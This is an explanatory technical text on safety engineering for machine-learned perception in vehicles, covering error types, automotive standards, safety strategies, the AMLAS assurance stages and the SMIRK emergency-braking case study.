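# Practical machine-learning safety: applying safety strategies across the lifecycle of learned components

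## Learned components and the ways they fail in the open world

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Cars use learned components to find pedestrians, lanes and other vehicles in camera images, and hospitals use them in diagnosis. People can get hurt when such a component errs, and in engineering, machine-learning safety means keeping that risk acceptably low. This is hardest in the open world, where nobody can list or collect all the possible inputs in advance. On a city street, for example, pedestrians push prams, carry ladders and dress up for carnival, and no set of photographs will contain every variation. Engineers therefore define an operating domain (called an operational design domain in industry), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and users for which they intend the system to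 work. Even within those limits, there are far too many possible inputs to collect.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a small, fully public example, a pedestrian emergency-braking system called SMIRK that runs in an industry-grade simulator. Its makers published it with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. SMIRK's learned component is a neural network of the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, which divides the camera image into a grid of cells. Each cell predicts boxes around possible objects, and the network gives each box a class, such as pedestrian, and a confidence score. A further step removes duplicate boxes for the same object, which it identifies by their overlap. If a pedestrian remains in the car's path, the rest of the system can start to brake.

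### Training, testing and use

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters until its boxes closely match the labels supplied by people or, in SMIRK's case, by a simulator. Developers test the finished network on labelled images that the training algorithm never used. Borg and colleagues keep two such sets: internal test data, which the developers consult while they work, and verification data, which must not influence training. In use there are no labels, so the software doesn't register a mistake when the detector misses someone on the road.

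The figure that developers would like to have is the generalisation error. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, a survey of some 300 papers, define it as

R(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from D.

Here h is the trained model, x an input, y its correct label and D the distribution that supplies the data. For a detector that only reports whether an image contains a pedestrian, R(h) is the chance that it gives the wrong answer on a new image from D. Developers cannot compute R(h) because they have only a finite sample, not D itself, so they estimate it by counting the errors on m held-out images and dividing by m.

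That count is informative under the assumption that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). If the test images are independent draws from D, the held-out error rate is an unbiased estimate of R(h). Suppose the detector errs on 250 of 10,000 held-out images. The estimate is 2.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.2% to 2.8%. If the images on the road also come from D, the interval applies to the error rate there too.

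The assumption can fail without any visible sign. Ten thousand frames from a hundred video clips are not ten thousand independent images, since neighbouring frames show the same person in the same light, so the true interval is wider than the formula gives. A developer who tries twenty models and keeps the one with the best test score gets a score that is too high, which is why SMIRK's verification data are kept separate. There is even less reason to assume that test data represent conditions on the road. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, observe that developers usually split one body of data into a training part and a test part. The two parts therefore resemble each other, but their relation to the data in operation is unknown or merely assumed.

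R(h) also weighs all errors equally, so detecting a pedestrian on an empty road counts the same as missing a child. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, add that safety-critical cases tend to be rare, so even a representative data set contains few of them. A detector can therefore have an excellent average score over all images and still do badly on the safety-critical ones.

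### Generalisation, distributional and adversarial error

Mohseni and colleagues sort prediction errors into generalisation errors, distributional errors and adversarial errors.

Generalisation error is the error a model makes even when conditions match those in its training data. For example, a detector may miss a man stepping out from behind a parked van on a dry street at noon, even though such streets are common in the training set. The cause may be wrong labels, too few examples of half-hidden people, a network of the wrong size or a poor training method.

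Distributional error is the increase in error when the data in use no longer follow the distribution of the training data. The weather may change, a class may become more or less common, or objects may appear that are unlike anything in the training set. A change in the mix of conditions can cause distributional error by itself. The shares in the "test set" column below come from an example specification by Kuwajima and colleagues; the error rates and winter shares are invented for illustration.

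| Condition | Error rate | Share of test set | Share of winter driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, day | 1% | 40% | 15% |
| Fine, night | 3% | 30% | 25% |
| Rain, day | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| Rain, night | 8% | 10% | 40% |
| Overall error | | 2.5% | 4.5% |

Both columns describe the same model, with the same error rate in each condition. The distributional error is 2 percentage points, and more testing on the original mix would not reveal it.

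Reflective clothing provides a probable case from real roads. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three small SUVs for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. They drove each car at 40 km/h towards a mannequin on a crosswalk at night, varying the street lighting and the mannequin's clothes. The Subaru Forester hit the mannequin in 2% of its 53 trials, the Honda CR-V in 84% of 55 and the Mazda CX-5 in 88% of 59. With street lighting, the Honda slowed for a mannequin in plain black or white. It never slowed for one in a reflective running jacket or one with reflective strips at the joints, a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a moving body. The Mazda never slowed for the strips either, although under the brightest lighting it cut its speed by 84% for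 plain black.

Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have broken up the human outline. Because they tested whole vehicles from the outside, the fault could lie in the sensors or in the detection algorithm, so distributional error is a likely but unconfirmed explanation. They also warn that the standard test mannequin may encourage manufacturers to design narrowly for it. This is another form of the i.i.d. problem, because the test resembles the development data more than it resembles the street. The AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* summarises a later report by the motoring organisation AAA, which found that vehicles avoided 60% of impacts at night in 2025, up from none in 2019. The effects of high-visibility clothing still ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

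Adversarial error occurs when someone deliberately alters an input to make the model err without changing what the input means to a human. In the laboratory, the alteration is often a faint pattern of noise over the whole image. On the road, an attacker could compute a pattern that suppresses the detector's "pedestrian" output, print it as a patch, and stick it on a coat or a lamp post. A low R(h) is weak evidence of safety against such attacks, because R(h) measures expected error on randomly drawn inputs, whereas the attacker searches for the worst case.

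Comparing error rates helps to identify what has gone wrong. If the detector errs on 0.5% of training images and 2.5% of held-out images, it has probably fitted accidental details of the training set. If it errs on 2.5% of held-out images and 4.5% of labelled images from the road, the data have shifted. A single missed pedestrian is not enough to distinguish generalisation error from distributional error, because both are rates over many inputs. Terminology varies between papers. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, uses "generalisation error" for the gap between training and test error, and "operational error" for the error rate in deployment.

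### Safety, dependability and security

Any of these errors can occur without causing an accident. Mohseni and colleagues therefore reserve the word "safety" for the whole system and use "dependability" for a component's ability to keep prediction errors low in its operating domain. The system's safety also depends on its other parts. A car that tracks people across many frames and also carries radar may be safe with a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame out of forty, while a car whose brakes respond late may be unsafe even with a better detector. Security concerns harm caused by an adversary and applies to both components and systems. Machine-learning papers often use "safety" to mean a model's resistance to attack, so engineers have to translate the term when they read them.

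The standards for road vehicles take a similar approach. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. It sets out how to avoid and control random hardware failures and systematic failures, including software bugs.

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) concerns hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the specification or performance is insufficient. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers these hazards, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, but excludes cybersecurity threats.

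A broken memory chip that freezes the camera image falls under ISO 26262. A detector that runs exactly as built but overlooks a man in a reflective jacket falls under ISO 21448, whose introduction names machine learning as an area where such weaknesses are especially relevant (ISO, 2022). The patch on the lamp post falls under ISO/SAE 21434. This division leaves a practical gap. ISO 26262's detailed requirements for writing software assume code, and Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, noted that the SOTIF draft of the time worked through hazard analysis and vehicle tests and had no counterpart to those requirements. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

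### Why methods for written code fit badly

Mohseni and colleagues identify five gaps, and one of them, the missing specification, causes several of the others. Under ISO 26262, a developer states completely what a software unit must do and then checks each refinement against that statement. Salay and colleagues ask, as earlier researchers had, what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. People need examples as well as rules to define such categories. A developer can write partial rules, such as one that discards any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall, but no list of such rules fully defines a pedestrian.

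Salay and Czarnecki argue, I think rightly, that a training set is not a specification, because a specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs and a training set covers only the inputs in it. Successful training is not verification either, since it shows only that the model fits the examples used to build it. Kuwajima and colleagues propose a more workable substitute, in which developers specify the test data in advance, including the mix of weather and times of day and the performance required in each condition, and treat that as the requirement.

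Assessors also cannot check a trained network by reading it. In written code, they can trace a requirement to the lines that implement it, but the detector's behaviour lies in a very large number of parameters, none of which stands for "pedestrian". Researchers have built tools that highlight the parts of an image that influenced an output, and one of them showed that a steering network responded to lane markings, road edges and parked cars. That is reassuring, but Mohseni and colleagues point out that nobody has shown such explanations to be complete, and that developers use them mostly to improve networks and seldom to support a safety assessment. Retraining on a slightly different data set can also produce a network with quite different internals, so an earlier inspection may no longer apply.

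A learned component can have far too many possible inputs to test them all. A grey image of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 shades has 256^4096 possible values, roughly 10^9864. Formally proving a network correct is NP-hard, so in practice the effort can grow explosively with the size of the problem. The usual measures of test completeness do not help much either. For written code, testers check that their tests have run every statement and every branch. In a typical image network, a single picture runs nearly all the code because every input goes through the same multiplications, so full statement coverage shows almost nothing about how the network will treat the next picture.

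A learned component keeps making some errors even after good training, whereas a programmer who finds a bug can remove it. With an error rate of 2.5% at ten images a second, the detector in the earlier example gives 900 wrong answers an hour. Many will be harmless or last for one frame, but the designer has to assume that failures will happen. Salay and colleagues doubt that more or better data alone can lower the error rate enough for functions in the highest risk classes. They recommend fault tolerance, for instance two detectors with different models and training sets, and an alarm that goes off when they disagree.

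The fifth gap is in monitoring. Monitors for ordinary software look for crashes, broken sensors or values outside a permitted range, so they would not detect that a network has missed a pedestrian. The network's own confidence score is not a reliable probability that its output is right, because neural networks can give wrong outputs with high confidence, especially after a distribution shift or under attack. A rule such as "brake only above 0.9" or "hand over below 0.5" therefore needs evidence that the scores are reliable enough to support it.

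### How much of ISO 26262 still applies

Salay and colleagues tried to measure the misfit. Part 6 of ISO 26262, in the 2011 edition, lists 75 techniques for software development, of which 34 concern the single software unit and the others the architecture that joins the units. The researchers assumed that developers would use machine learning only inside units and would program the architecture by hand. They then sorted the unit-level techniques into three classes:

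- "Ok", if the technique applies unchanged. Analysis of boundary values does, because it treats the unit as a black box. So does fault injection, where the tester breaks links in the network or changes weights at random.
- "Adapt", if it needs alteration. A walk-through, in which colleagues step through the code together, is the example.
- "N/A", if it makes sense only for code. A rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a trained network.

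The standard grades each technique as highly recommended, recommended or neither. The grade depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a risk class that runs from A (lowest) to D (highest). The researchers therefore calculated percentages for each grade and averaged them over the four levels. About 40% of the techniques were "N/A", regardless of which grades the researchers included.

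Forty per cent of 34 is about 14 techniques. Mohseni and colleagues cite the figure as a share of software safety methods in general, without the restriction to units, so readers may think it applies to the whole standard. The count also gives a naming rule the same weight as a testing method within each group, so it measures how much of the text applies, not how much safety is lost. Three researchers sorted the techniques by judgement, though they made their data public.

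Salay and Czarnecki's follow-up covers 83 methods and assesses how many of those for verification (checking a design or its implementation against the requirements) and testing remain usable when either the specification is missing or the implementation is unreadable, but not both. Its percentages give a highly recommended method twice the weight of a recommended one. With no specification but a readable implementation, 50% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remain usable. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, the figures are 26% for verification and 97% for testing. A deep pedestrian detector has both problems, so neither pair of figures describes it.

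## How safety strategies correspond to techniques and stages of development

Engineers had general ways of making machines and structures safe long before they trained neural networks. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, describes four that many branches of engineering share:

- Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of containing it. A builder uses fireproof materials, for example, instead of keeping flammable ones cool.
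- Safety factors give a structure spare strength. A bridge with a factor of 2 can carry twice the heaviest load that it will meet in practice.
- Negative feedback shuts a machine down when it fails or its operator loses control. The dead man's handle stops a train if the driver falls asleep.
- Independent safety barriers stand one behind another, so that the next one still works if the one before it fails.

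*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collects 24 principles from the literature and divides them into inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Machine-learning researchers later borrowed these four groups. Safety reserves include safety factors (the ratio of the load a structure can bear to the load its designers planned for) and safety margins (the difference between the two). A safe-fail system stays safe when it stops working as intended, like a circuit with a blown fuse. Procedural safeguards lie outside the system's core function and include audits, operator training and posted warnings. The grouping is partly a matter of convenience. Independent barriers once had their own group, but the *Handbook of Safety Principles*, whose introduction Möller and Hansson wrote with two colleagues, places them under safety reserves.

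Hansson justifies these practices by distinguishing risk, where engineers know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated chance of sinking is so small that lifeboats would cost over $1 billion per life saved. Hansson would fit them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous. The Titanic had sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger, and lifeboats for about half the people on board.

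### Varshney's translation into machine learning

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) defines safety as reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. An event is harmful if the severity of its effect on people exceeds some threshold, so a badly ranked news story does not count. Risk is the expected severity when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of those probabilities, which more knowledge could in principle remove.

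Ordinary training deals only with risk. The algorithm looks for a model h with a low average loss on m training examples,

R_emp(h) = (1/m) Σ L(h(x_i), y_i),

where L measures how far the model's output h(x_i) is from the label y_i. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R_emp(h) is the error rate on the training set.

Varshney finds three kinds of uncertainty that this does not address. The data in use may differ from the training data in unknown ways. Even if the distribution is right, there may be no examples from large regions of possible inputs, and the model's answers there depend on assumptions built into its form. Finally, a system in use makes a limited number of predictions, so its actual error rate can be much higher than its long-run average. If a diagnostic model errs on 2% of patients and a small clinic uses it on 20, there is a 6% chance that it errs on two or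 more, an error rate of at least 10%.

Varshney then finds a machine-learning counterpart for each engineering strategy. For inherently safe design, he proposes models that people can read and features that are causally related to the outcome. A diagnostic model might associate a particular scanner with disease because the hospital uses that scanner for its sickest patients. If the model is a short list of rules, a reviewer can find the rule that uses the scanner and delete it. The model may then score lower on test data from the same hospital, but its accuracy will drop less when the scanner changes. In the longer *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) add that explaining an opaque network afterwards does not make it inherently safe, because the explanation is not the rule the network applies.

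For safety reserves, Varshney uses the symbol θ for whatever the developer does not know, such as the mix of weather in use. R(h, θ) is the expected loss of model h under θ, and R*(θ) is the loss of the best model for that θ. The developer chooses the h with the smallest value of

max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)],

or of the corresponding ratio. The pedestrian detector in the winter-driving example errs on 2.5% of images in the test mix and 4.5% in the winter mix. Suppose the only alternative errs on 3% in every condition. The original detector is at worst 1.5 percentage points behind the better choice, in winter, while the alternative is at worst 0.5 points behind, in the test mix. A developer who looks only at the test set would pick the original, and one who wants a reserve would pick the alternative. The reserve covers only the mixes that the developer thought to include. Varshney and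 Alemzadeh also apply the idea of a safety factor to fairness, for example by limiting the expected harm to a protected group to 5/4 of the harm to others.

In machine learning, safe fail corresponds to the reject option, where the model declines to answer and a person examines the case. Developers usually trigger it near the decision boundary, where the model's answer switches from one class to another. This works where training examples are plentiful, but where there are none, the boundary's position is largely arbitrary, and an unfamiliar input can lie far from it and receive a confident wrong answer. Varshney would therefore always send rare combinations of features to a person. A car may not have time for human review, and for decisions made in milliseconds, Varshney and Alemzadeh consider only options like a dead man's switch practical.

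His procedural safeguards are open code and data that outsiders can audit, and software interfaces that help non-specialists set up training and evaluation properly.

### The two tables by Mohseni and colleagues

In their 2020 paper on autonomous vehicles, Mohseni and colleagues turned this scheme into a table of techniques. Under inherently safe design they list design specification, implementation transparency and formal verification, though they think the field is far from inherently safe AI. Under safe fail they list uncertainty estimation and run-time detectors for errors on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Under safety margins they list domain generalisation (training a model to work in domains from which it has seen no data) and robustness to corruptions such as snow or sensor noise. They leave out Varshney's causal features and fairness limits, and mention procedural safeguards and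 adversarial attacks only when discussing future work.

Two of the borrowed terms changed meaning. "Transparency" now includes image-highlighting tools, the kind of after-the-fact explanation that Varshney and Alemzadeh excluded from inherently safe design. "Safety margin" now means the difference between a model's performance in training and in operation. This reverses the usual sense, in which a larger margin is better, as in a bridge. A clearer definition is the error rate that the rest of the system can tolerate minus the component's error rate in use. If the car can tolerate a 5% error rate, the detector's margin is 2.5 percentage points in the test mix and 0.5 in winter. Robustness techniques help preserve that margin when conditions change.

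The later taxonomy by Mohseni and colleagues regroups everything under three headings: inherently safe design, enhancing performance and robustness, and run-time error detection. These contain nine kinds of solution and 26 kinds of technique. The performance group replaces the safety margin and includes almost anything that lowers error, such as larger networks and cleaner labels. The table now includes defences against attack, with adversarial training under performance and attack detection under run-time detection. "Safe fail" now covers only detecting the error, not the car's response to it. Procedural safeguards are mentioned in the text but have no row in the table.

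The taxonomy also stretches inherently safe design to include testing, even end-to-end simulation, though a test can reveal a hazard without removing it. By Hansson's definition, a road closed to pedestrians is a better example of inherently safe design than a well-tested pedestrian detector.

### Stages of development

The taxonomy does not tell a developer when to do what. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide an order of work. Their method, from the University of York, builds the safety case for a learned component in parallel with the component itself. It has six stages:

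1. **Scoping.** Engineers start from the safety requirements, environment and architecture of the whole system and decide what the component must contribute. A backup sensor or human supervisor can reduce the burden on it.
2. **Safety requirements.** They translate that contribution into terms that suit a model. "Identify pedestrians at the crossing" becomes, in part, a limit on how much larger than the person a predicted box may be.
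3. **Data management.** They specify, produce and check separate data for development, internal testing and verification.
4. **Model learning.** They train the model and assess it on the internal test data.
5. **Model verification.** They test it on the verification data or prove properties of it formally.
6. **Model deployment.** They integrate the model and test the complete system.

Each stage ends with a written argument that follows a reusable pattern and cites the evidence from that stage. Together these arguments form the component's safety case. The team can repeat stages. For example, it may return to training, the data or the requirements after a failed verification test. Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for offline supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples before it goes into use.

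ISO/PAS 8800:2024, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, has a lifecycle similar to that of AMLAS but broader. It starts from the safety requirements that vehicle engineers assign to the AI system, then covers the choice of AI technology and architecture, the data, verification and validation, and safety analysis. Data sets have their own lifecycle, from requirements to maintenance. The specification also includes measures during operation, whereas the six stages of AMLAS end with the integration tests.

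The table below combines the four engineering strategies with the AMLAS stages and adds operation as a further stage. Each cell names a technique and, after the colon, the claim it can support if the work succeeds. Many of the technical entries come from the taxonomy, while those on speed, fallback and drivers concern the design of the whole system.

| Stage | Inherently safe design | Safety margin | Safe fail | Procedural safeguards |
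|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping and requirements | Narrow operating domain: the system does not face the excluded hazards | Stricter error limit than the system needs: some loss of accuracy is tolerable | Defined safe state: the system has a way out when a component fails | Stated duties of the user: people know what the system leaves to them |
| Data | Data specification: the data contain every listed condition | Augmentation, active learning: the data include variations and hard cases | Reserved unfamiliar examples: developers can tune and test a monitor | Independent inspection: reviewers have looked for gaps and wrong labels |
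| Training | Readable model, causal features: reviewers can check the actual decision rule | Regularisation, domain generalisation, adversarial training: error rises less when conditions change | Calibration, anomaly detector: low confidence or an anomaly signals a likely error | Development log: other engineers can repeat the training |
| Verification | Formal verification: a stated property holds for every input in a stated set | Tests by condition and on corrupted images: error stays within limits in those conditions | Tests of the monitor: it catches a measured share of errors | Separate test team: nobody tuned the model to the verification data |
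| Deployment | Enforced limits on speed and place: the system cannot run outside its domain | Second sensor, tracking across frames: one wrong frame need not cause a wrong action | Monitor with fallback: a detected error leads to a safe state | Driver display and training: the driver knows when to take over |
| Operation | Withdrawal from conditions that prove hazardous: the system no longer faces them | Comparison of road and test errors: the margin still exists | Review of alarms: the fallback works in practice | Incident reports, audits: developers learn of failures |

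Augmentation adds altered copies of existing images to the training set, and active learning selects the new images most worth labelling. Regularisation makes the model less likely to fit accidental details. Adversarial training adds images altered to fool the model to the training data, and calibration adjusts confidence scores to match how often the model is right.

Developers usually need techniques from every stage of development to carry out a safety strategy. To build a monitor for unfamiliar inputs, for example, they need to collect unfamiliar examples at the data stage, set an alarm threshold at the training stage, measure the monitor's performance at verification and provide a fallback at deployment. Without the fallback, the monitor may not make anyone safer, even if it detects every error.

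### SMIRK's place on the map

SMIRK, the simulated emergency-braking system, shows how a development team used such a map. The research institute RISE and several Swedish engineering companies built it in a two-year project. It assists a human driver on rural roads and can only brake. Its makers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

In SMIRK, the radar first finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds. The pedestrian detector then checks the latest camera image. If it finds a person, a second network, the anomaly detector, tests whether the image resembles the training data. A rule engine applies simple physical checks, such as that pedestrians stay on the ground. If the combined result passes a confidence threshold, the car brakes. Borg and colleagues call the stages after the pedestrian detector a safety cage.

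SMIRK's developers chose three entries from the 2020 table: design specification, implementation transparency and detection of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike anything in the training distribution. The specification is detailed, and the OOD detector does check inputs at run time. The claim to transparency is weaker, because the pedestrian detector has about 7.5 million parameters and doesn't explain its outputs. Outsiders can inspect the code, data and documents, but Varshney would class that as a procedural safeguard. The SMIRK feature that best fits Hansson's idea of inherently safe design is its very narrow operating domain, which is limited to clear daylight, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

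Several entries in the table stayed empty:

- **Formal verification.** Borg and colleagues relied on testing because it is much more mature for deep networks.
- **Defence against attacks.** They followed ISO 21448 in leaving attacks out.
- **Driver interface.** SMIRK works in the background and has no display for the driver.
- **Domain generalisation and robustness to corruption.** They name no technique for either. They do set requirements for pedestrians of different poses, sizes and appearances, but an operating domain of ideal conditions gives little reason to train for snow or darkness.

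The safety cage also shows that a technique can reduce one hazard and worsen another. On verification images of objects within 80 metres, it reduced false detections from 330 to 23 but increased missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. SMIRK does not brake when the cage rejects an image, which is safe if the object is a traffic cone but unsafe if it is a person the driver has not seen.

### Objections to the map

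Mohseni and colleagues limit their taxonomy to components, but accidents happen to whole systems. SMIRK's tests show why this limit matters. In one image, the detector's box overlapped too little with the correct one, so it counted as a false detection, although braking for that pedestrian would have been right. In one simulated run, a pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. The detector found the pedestrian in the first possible frame, but the car barely slowed down before hitting them, so a better detector could not have prevented the collision.

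AMLAS answers part of this objection, because its scoping stage derives the component's task from the system's hazards and its deployment stage tests the whole system. However, its argument for the component rests on the explicit assumption that engineers have assigned the component the right safety requirements. Someone has to justify that assumption in the safety case for the whole vehicle. The map is therefore useful only alongside a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle.

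Critics can also object that most of the techniques lower average error, which does not always lower harm. Suppose detector A errs on 250 of 10,000 images and detector B on 300, but A misses five people in the car's path and B misses one. If each such miss counts as 1,000 units of harm and any other error as 1, A's total is 5,245 and B's is 1,299, so B is safer despite its higher error rate. Varshney suggests using a loss function that depends on the situation x as well as on the prediction and the label, so that developers can train and test for the errors that hurt people.

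Cost-weighted training works only for harms that someone has foreseen and weighed. Varshney and Alemzadeh observe that a system such as a self-driving car has too many possible outcomes to list, let alone weigh. Cost-weighted training therefore belongs in the safety-margin column. The argument for the safe-fail and procedural columns is the same as Hansson's argument for lifeboats.

An older scheme has a category that the map lacks. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr divide the means of achieving dependability into fault prevention, fault tolerance, fault removal and fault forecasting. Prevention roughly matches inherently safe design, tolerance matches safe fail, and removal matches testing followed by repair. Forecasting means estimating how many faults remain, how often they will occur and what they will lead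 to. (These researchers use "dependability" more broadly than Mohseni and colleagues do, and count safety as one of its attributes.)

Forecasting could reasonably be placed with the stages instead of the strategies, since it reduces no risk by itself. Verification estimates the error rate before release, and monitoring in operation corrects the estimate. But a developer who uses the map as a checklist could then fill every column and still have no figure for the remaining risk. Whoever decides on release needs that figure and needs to know how reliable it is. Hansson gives a reason to value such knowledge even though it makes nothing safer directly: when engineers choose between designs, less uncertainty about the dangers puts stricter bounds on the risk they accept.

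Mohseni and colleagues offer the taxonomy as a way to check the "coverage and diversity" of a system's safety strategies. The most serious objection is that having several strategies helps only if they do not all fail together. On 24 June 1982, all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 stopped when it flew through volcanic ash near Java. The crew restarted engines and landed, but having four engines had not protected the aircraft against a cause that affected them all. In *When Failure is an Option*, a study of aviation regulation, Downer (2009) argues that regulators predict the effects of redundancy imperfectly because of ambiguities in their reasoning about it.

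SMIRK has the same weakness. Its pedestrian detector and anomaly detector use the same camera and were trained on the same simulated data, so an unrealistic feature of the simulator could affect both. The checks also form a chain, so each one helps prevent unnecessary braking but adds another point at which SMIRK can fail to brake for a person.

Developers can make techniques less likely to fail together by using different sensors, training data and methods, as Salay and colleagues recommend for pairs of detectors. Even then, two detectors may both miss a half-hidden child. A team that fills several columns of the table should therefore record which sensor, data and assumptions each technique depends on, and test the techniques together on the inputs most likely to make them all fail.

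## Setting the operating domain, hazards and numerical requirements

Before anyone trains a network, the team has to decide where it will work, what its errors could do there, and how many errors the car can tolerate. The work usually runs in this order:

1. State the operating domain.
2. Find the hazards to which the component could contribute.
3. Decide what the component must do about each hazard.
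4. Turn those duties into numbers that a test can check.
5. Ask other people to review the result.

SMIRK's developers published their requirements in enough detail for a reader to check the numbers against each other, and some of them don't fit.

### The operating domain

Under J3016, the engineering society SAE's standard for automated-driving terms, an operating domain can restrict the environment, location, time of day, and traffic or road features. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, apply that definition to a self-driving car on British roads in daylight. They narrow the domain to reduce the variety of inputs; leaving out other countries, for instance, removes their traffic signs.

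SMIRK's developers adapted most of their requirements from that paper but chose a much narrower domain. It is limited to a single asphalt lane through open fields, with clear markings and a gravel shoulder, in clear daylight with no other traffic. The car has clean sensors and travels at no more than 70 km/h. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a constant direction at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

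Each condition excluded from the operating domain reduces the amount of testing needed. Borg and colleagues planned their tests by dividing six features of an encounter, such as the pedestrian's speed and starting point, into ranges, which gave 2,430 combinations. Adding three kinds of weather and three levels of light would have raised the total to 21,870.

Narrowing the domain also means the system is available less often. In the invented winter example from the first section, the detector errs on 4.5% of images overall and on 8% of those from rainy nights. If the developers exclude rainy nights, the error rate in the remaining winter driving falls to about 2.2% without any change to the network, but the system is then unavailable for 40% of winter driving. A driverless car would have to cancel those trips or have a person drive. An emergency brake would give no help to a pedestrian on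 a rainy night, although a detector that errs on 8% of images could often have helped. A narrower domain can therefore improve the component's record without making pedestrians safer, because their safety also depends on what takes over outside the domain.

The restrictions must also be enforceable. Software can disable itself above 70 km/h or in the dark, but nobody can make a pedestrian keep to a constant speed and direction. Gauerhof and colleagues similarly assume that people cross only at the crossing, which they say keeps their scenario concrete. Such assumptions simplify the analysis, but pedestrians who don't behave as assumed are still a hazard.

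### Missed pedestrians and ghost braking

In a hazard analysis, engineers ask how a component's errors could hurt somebody. They need to know what the car does with a wrong output, but not why the network produced it. At a workshop with all the partner organisations, Borg and colleagues identified two hazards and rated each for severity and controllability (the chance that someone can still prevent the harm).

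| Hazard | Severity | Controllability |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian: SMIRK fails to brake for a person | Very high: high risk of death | High: the driver can brake |
| Ghost braking: SMIRK brakes when it should not | High: can be fatal | Very low: the driver cannot counteract it |

Both rows depend on facts outside the network. The driver can brake for a missed pedestrian only if the driver is watching, and Hawkins and colleagues warn about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated systems. A driverless car would have no controllability, so the same miss rate would be far more dangerous. Ghost braking would most obviously kill by causing a collision from behind, which cannot happen in a domain without other traffic. The ghost-braking rating is therefore cautious for SMIRK as specified but would be realistic on an ordinary road.

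ISO 26262 also rates exposure, meaning how often the car is in a situation where the error could do harm. With all three factors and a tolerable accident rate, a team could calculate what it needs from the component. Suppose it tolerates one collision in 100,000 dangerous encounters, and drivers fail to brake in one encounter in 100. SMIRK may then fail in one encounter in 1,000. If drivers come to rely on it and fail in one encounter in ten, SMIRK may fail in only one in 10,000. (This assumes that SMIRK and the driver fail independently, which is optimistic for a half-hidden child.)

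SMIRK's 93% accuracy figure comes from AMLAS, where Hawkins and colleagues use it to illustrate what a requirement looks like. Borg and colleagues report that they confirmed the figure for SMIRK in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. Those results are evidence that SMIRK works with a detector that accurate in the tested scenarios, but they don't show what accident rate would result from 93% accuracy.

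### From the hazard to a duty for the component

SMIRK's top-level requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Its developers split this into two requirements. The component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar gives a time to collision of less than four seconds, and it must reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. The second requirement only partly covers "only if", because scenes that resemble the training data can also cause false alarms. The developers therefore need a general limit on false positives too.

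Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. At 70 km/h a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which is probably why most of SMIRK's limits apply within 80 metres. If full braking slows the car by 8 m/s², a plausible value for dry asphalt, it stops in about 24 metres, so braking at four seconds leaves plenty of room. However, a person running towards the car at 15 km/h is four seconds from collision at 94 metres, where those limits do not yet apply. Borg and colleagues treat everything beyond 80 metres as outside the domain, and in their tests the component missed 24% of the images of children there. This is probably harmless, since the runner is still 3.4 seconds from collision at 80 metres.

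A simple physics calculation can also reveal a weak justification. Gauerhof and colleagues require their car to identify pedestrians when it is 50 metres from the crossing. They reason that a car at 60 km/h needs about 50 metres to stop, because comfortable braking slows it by about 20 km/h every second. But at that rate the car stops in three seconds at an average speed of 30 km/h, so it travels only 25 metres. It would travel 50 metres in that time if it did not brake at all. The requirement is conservative and leaves 1.5 seconds to detect the person and react, but a team that applied the same reasoning to a faster car would not know how much margin it had.

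SMIRK calculates time to collision by assuming that the car and the pedestrian both keep their current speed and direction, so a pedestrian waiting at the roadside does not count as on a collision course until she steps out. If she steps out when the car is 20 metres away and travelling at 70 km/h, SMIRK triggers one second before impact, but the car needs 24 metres to stop.

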